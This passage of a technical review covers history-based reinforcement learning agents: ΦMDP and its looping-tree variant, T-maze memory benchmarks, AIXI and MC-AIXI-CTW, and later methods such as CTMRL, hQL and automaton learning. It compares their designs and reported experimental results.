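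LSTMs have done well on short corridors. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained several networks by trial and error on corridors of up to 5 or 10 cells. An LSTM succeeded in every test on the classic maze with one junction. A transformer called GTrXL succeeded in 43% to 57% of cases, which is about what guessing would achieve. Its window was long enough for the whole episode, so the researchers suspect that it trained poorly because rewards were rare. Their maze is easier than the 2012 version in one respect, because the agent can observe its position in the corridor.

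They also joined several corridors together, each with a new signal that replaces the last. With ten corridors of 10 cells, the LSTM completed all ten in 83% of cases and GTrXL in 2%. When the corridor lengths varied at random up to 10 cells, the LSTM completed all ten every time. A looping tree for the TMaze can already handle this kind of change, because the agent never looks back beyond the latest signal.

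*Memo* (2025) uses a T-maze with a much longer corridor, of length 2,000, to compare two ways of giving a transformer a long memory. One keeps adding summaries of past experience, and the other repeatedly rewrites a single summary. Across several tasks, the rewriting method typically needed much more training, because gradients from the end have to pass back through every rewrite to reach the signal. With accumulated summaries, the network can refer to an early one directly.

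*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reached a 100% success rate on corridors of one million steps. Its transformer has a window of only 10 steps, but each layer also has a separate memory with a limited number of slots. New information first fills the empty slots and then updates the slot that has gone longest without a change, so a signal can survive for a long time in a slot that the network does not update. Cherepanov and colleagues trained the network on short corridors, using three segments of 10 steps, and then tested it on the long ones.

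This is much farther than the 160 cells of 2012, but the two results measure different abilities. ELMUR learned by imitating demonstrations of correct behaviour, so it never had to find the reward itself, which is where LSTΦMDP usually failed. Given the six-state tree and a good policy, LSTΦMDP could in principle also remember the signal for a million steps, but at the junction it would have to read back through a million observations to find it.

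## How the method relates to AIXI, and what followed it

Before he proposed ΦMDP, Hutter had described an ideal agent, AIXI, for the same general problem. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and plans using the whole mixture. No computer can run it, so researchers have looked for approximations. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, is built on suffix trees, and the ΦMDP group compared several of its own agents with it.

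### What AIXI computes

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action at time t as

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the brackets after each max and Σ name the variable it runs over, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Programs that contradict the history drop out. The rest of the formula is planning: the agent averages over everything it might observe and assumes that it will pick the best action at each later step.

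AIXI needs little experience to learn. If the shortest description of the true environment takes K bits, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to at most K ln 2, however long the agent runs. For a 100-bit environment, the total is at most about 69. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is also optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that any deterministic agent, including AIXI, keeps falling short in some environments by close to a quarter of the maximum return.

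AIXI is incomputable because there are infinitely many programs to weigh, some of them run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. More computing time brings the weights closer to their true values, but nobody can know how close. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that the weighting is incomputable even without the planning.

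### How MC-AIXI-CTW approximates it

Veness and colleagues replaced both parts of the formula with something a computer can handle. Their agent mixes all suffix trees up to a set depth instead of all programs, weighting each tree by 2 to the power of minus its code length. Context tree weighting (CTW) does this without listing the trees. It encodes the history in bits and counts, at each node, which bits followed that context. It then calculates two probabilities for those bits at the node. The first uses the node's own counts, as if the tree stopped there, and the second multiplies the results of its two children, as if the tree went on. CTW averages the two to get the node's result, and the result at the root equals the weighted mixture over all the trees. There are billions of trees up to depth 6, but each new bit changes only the seven nodes on one path.

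Planning also has to be approximated. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are eight possibilities per step and about a billion over ten steps. MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of them by Monte Carlo tree search, using the mixture as a simulator. Each simulation first favours actions that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a situation that is new to the search, it adds a node to the tree, chooses actions by a simple fixed rule up to the horizon, and updates the estimated reward of every node it passed. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It is slow because it has to search again before every action.

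### Is ΦMDP an approximation of AIXI?

ΦMDP addresses the same general problem as AIXI and also prefers short descriptions, but it works differently:

| | AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW | LSTΦMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | All computable environments | All suffix trees to a set depth | Looping suffix trees |
| Use of candidates | Weighted mixture | Weighted mixture | The one with the lowest Cost found |
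| What it predicts | Observations and rewards | Observations and rewards | States and rewards |
| Choice of action | Full search to the horizon | Simulations at every step | Value iteration once per epoch |

Picking one model can reasonably approximate a mixture. If the weights come from code lengths, the model with the shortest total code has the largest weight. With only two models, a ten-bit difference gives the shorter one over 99.9% of the weight, so the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring the other. If the difference is one bit, the shorter one has only two thirds of the weight, and an agent that commits to it ignores a serious alternative.

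This argument applies only loosely to ΦMDP, because the Cost leaves out the observations and so doesn't measure how well a map explains the whole history. A ΦMDP agent also has no mixture from which to measure its uncertainty. AIXI gathers information when doing so increases the expected reward of its plan, while LSTΦMDP relies on random actions and the fictitious garden-of-Eden state. Although its theory doesn't call for them, MC-AIXI-CTW also used random actions in Kim and Lee's experiments, starting at a rate of at least 99%. "AIXI approximation" is a fair label for MC-AIXI-CTW but misleading for ΦMDP, which is better described as a different approach to the problem AIXI solves in theory. Nguyen and colleagues themselves call MC-AIXI-CTW the more principled of the two.

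A mixture also needs depth, as a rough estimate for MC-AIXI-CTW on the TMaze shows. Each step uses two bits for the observation, two for the action and one for the reward, so a 50-cell corridor takes up about 250 bits of history. A binary tree that reaches back that far along a single path has about 500 nodes and therefore an initial weight of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Remembering the signal saves at most about one bit per turn, so the agent would need some 500 turns at the junction before this tree outweighed the shallow ones. The looping tree of Daswani and colleagues takes only 15 bits to describe. Planning would probably be the bigger obstacle, since a simulation has to run 50 steps ahead to reach the reward, and random actions will hardly ever lead there.

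### CTΦMDP against MC-AIXI-CTW

The direct comparisons all involve ΦMDP agents without loops. In 2011, Nguyen and colleagues ran CTΦMDP on four tasks from the MC-AIXI-CTW paper: Tiger, a 4×4 grid, a cheese maze, and Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. In the grid, the observations carry no information, so the agent must remember its own moves to find the rewarding corner. In the maze, which has 11 cells, a mouse observes only the walls around it. The researchers tested each agent by switching off learning and exploration and averaging its reward over 5,000 actions and 10 runs.

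| Task | States in CTΦMDP's tree | Result against MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps |
| Tiger | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps |
| Cheese maze | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | Comparable |

CTΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. After searching for a tree, CTΦMDP makes only one quick Q-learning update per step, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW updates its model and plans again at every step. MC-AIXI-CTW also uses more memory with every step as it adds nodes to its trees.

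The evidence supports the narrow conclusion that a single well-chosen tree can do as well as the mixture on small tasks that need only a short memory. Nguyen and colleagues published no error bars and ran the comparison themselves, though with help from Veness. The speed advantage is easier to accept than the exact equality of rewards because it follows from how the two agents work.

### Replacing the random search

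With limited time, the random search may not find even a good tree. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) avoids this problem with an agent called CTMRL, which computes the best tree directly. Its method is closely related to CTW, but where CTW averages the two options at each node, stopping or going on, context tree maximising keeps the better one and so ends up with a single tree. Nguyen's thesis, *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, gives the computing time as linear. On six tasks, CTMRL found policies as good as those of MC-AIXI-CTW in about a tenth of the time.

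This shortcut works because the two sides of a branch don't affect each other, so the method can handle each one separately. Loops remove that independence, because a looping leaf sends its histories back to an ancestor, where they mix with histories from other branches. Whether the loop helps then depends on how the tree divides the mixed histories. So neither CTW nor context tree maximising extends to looping trees in any obvious way, and LSTΦMDP uses random search instead.

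One of the six tasks was Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man on a 17 × 17 map. At each step the agent receives 16 bits, which show adjacent walls and food, ghosts in each direction, the smell of food up to four cells away, and whether it has eaten a power pill. There are 65,536 possible observations, and a single split in an ordinary suffix tree would create a leaf for each. CTMRL avoided this by splitting on single bits, but it had to discard its trees at the start of every learning loop to save memory, and it needed 100 million steps.

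### Scoring maps by value

In 2013 Daswani and colleagues changed the Cost itself. Their history-based Q-learning, or hQL, ignores how well a map predicts the next state and asks how well it predicts the return:

Cost(φ) = min over Q of ½ Σ Δₜ² + (β/2) · |S| · |A| · log n

Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ max(a) Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and Δₜ is the error that Q-learning is meant to reduce at each step. The second term adds a penalty for every combination of state and action. With the setting for Tiger (β = 1.5, three actions) and 10,000 steps of history, adding a state must lower the first term by about 30 to reduce the total. This criterion corrects a weakness of the original Cost, which favored maps for predicting observations that have no effect on reward.

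The new Cost also works without a table of states. Daswani and colleagues tried maps made of separate features, such as "the observation two steps ago was a growl on the left". Five such features were enough for Tiger. With three actions, they required 15 numbers, while the best suffix tree, which had seven states, required 21. In the cheese maze, the features required 36 numbers and the tree 64.

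Such a feature can also refer to a distant event without a deep tree, because it points directly to one position in the past, but that position is fixed. In the TMaze, a feature for "49 steps ago" picks out the signal only if the agent walked directly to the junction, while a loop picks it out after any number of detours. hQL improves on the Cost, but it has no loops and so lacks the main strength of LSTΦMDP.

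The version with features was small enough for Pocman:

| Agent | Cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of context | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of context | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| hQL with features | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

The 96-bit agent, which had the original settings, ran out of memory, so Daswani and colleagues compared hQL with a reduced version that remembered two steps and planned two steps ahead, instead of four for each. They argue that the reduction may even have helped the agent, since avoiding walls and ghosts and eating nearby food takes little memory. hQL used about a 36th of the reduced version's memory (their conclusion has a 20th, which doesn't match the table) and about a third of the time on an eighth of the cores.

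They described the rewards as comparable. A year later, in a summary of the framework, Hutter and his co-authors wrote that hQL had "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, and Daswani makes a similar claim in his thesis. The 2013 experiment supports the weaker claim that the rewards were comparable, because each agent had only one run and MC-AIXI-CTW was used in a reduced form. The savings in memory and time are much too large to be due to chance.

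Part of the memory saving came from deleting old history, so that hQL never kept much more than the last 100,000 steps. This reduces the need to store the whole history, which is one of the two obstacles that Daswani's thesis leaves open. Deleting history would need more care with a looping tree, because if the cut falls in the middle of a corridor, the agent may look for a signal that has been deleted.

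The thesis covers looping trees and hQL, then turns to a circular problem in large environments, where an agent must explore systematically to find a good map but can't do so without already having one. LSTΦMDP's failures in the TMaze are a small example of this problem. Daswani got around it by giving the agent the true value of any action during training, and tested this on Atari games. In the group's early work on these games, the values came from a tree search with access to the simulator. The researchers deliberately made the search play some bad moves, because a record of perfect play contains no information about mistakes.

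### Maps that do not produce an MDP

The original aim of ΦMDP was to find a map whose states form an MDP. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), Hutter proved that this requirement is stricter than necessary. If a map groups histories only when each action has nearly the same optimal value in all of them, an agent can treat the states as an MDP, solve it, and get a nearly optimal policy, even if the states do not form one. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Majeed extended this theory to maps that also group actions and studied when Q-learning converges on such states.

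The six-state TMaze tree, which puts all the corridor cells into one state, doesn't meet even this looser condition. In a 50-cell corridor with γ = 0.99, the optimal value rises from about −3.6 just after the signal to 0.3 just before the junction. The tree works because the best action is the same in every cell, but the theory also requires the cells to have similar optimal values.

These theorems also assume that someone supplies a suitable map. Majeed collects ideas for learning one, including a method based on minimum description length, and presents them as foundations for future algorithms. Nguyen's thesis deals with choosing from a given set of maps. Besides the algorithm whose loss grows as T^(2/3), it proposes three whose loss grows only as T^(1/2), the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, this reduces the total loss over a million steps from 10,000 to 1,000.

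### Learning automata instead of trees

Another line of research starts from finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a sequence. In a regular decision process, a hidden automaton captures everything about the past that matters for future observations and rewards. The TMaze is an example, since the automaton only has to track the signal and the position in the corridor. Looping trees are closely related, because a finite automaton that reads the history forwards can compute the same states as any looping tree, though it may need more states than the tree.

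Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, learn such automata from a fixed set of recorded experience. The learner decides whether two histories lead to the same state by comparing what happened after each. According to their *EWRL 2024 Poster* (2024), it keeps them apart if the difference in the frequency of some pattern is at least

√(2 log(2|X|/δ) / N)

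where |X| is the number of patterns it checks, δ sets the permitted risk of error, and N is the size of the smaller sample. With one pattern and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 27 percentage points for 100 cases and 8.6 for 1,000. The test would therefore merge two histories with reward rates of 60% and 50% after 100 cases each and separate them after 1,000, as the Cost did in the earlier example.

Given enough data, the automaton learner finds the smallest correct automaton with high probability, a guarantee that LSTΦMDP lacks. But it works from recorded data that must already cover the relevant situations, so it avoids the exploration problem that caused most of LSTΦMDP's failures. Deb and colleagues compared two versions of their method with FlexFringe, an existing automaton learner, on reward, time and number of states, and also varied the corridor length in Bakker's T-maze.

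### Approximations of AIXI since 2022

Newer approximations of AIXI have adopted the idea of mapping histories to states, but none uses loops. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, come closest to combining the two approaches. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, mixes trees as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but each branch can test any true-or-false statement about the history. To choose the statements, they start from Hutter's Cost and drop the code for the states, which amounts to setting α to 0.

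Their main test was controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people by quarantine and vaccination. The agent chose among 1,489 candidate statements and clearly beat two older methods that grow decision trees. It never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice is useless, because the available statements could not express this. In the TMaze, a statement such as "the latest signal was a 1" would serve the same purpose as a loop, but someone would have to include it among the candidates, whereas LSTΦMDP can find the loop by itself.

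*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent to which a person can add new maps while it is running. Each new map is initially treated as if it had predicted past rewards as well as the mixture did, and its weight then rises or falls depending on how well it predicts. Adding maps helps when all the original candidates were inadequate, which more data cannot fix.

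Other work tries to avoid the computationally intensive planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all possible action sequences. Kim and Lee go further with AIQI, which has no model of the environment and predicts the return of each action directly from the history. They prove that its behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if its candidate predictors include the correct one.

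A computable version of AIQI, which uses CTW, earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time on the 4×4 grid, Kuhn poker and a biased form of rock-paper-scissors. Kim and Lee had cut planning on the grid to 40 simulations per step to keep the runs short, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach the optimum with far more computation. Their agent switches from predicting observations to predicting returns, much as hQL did in 2013, but it keeps the mixture. Its memory is still limited to a fixed depth, at most 96 bits in these experiments.
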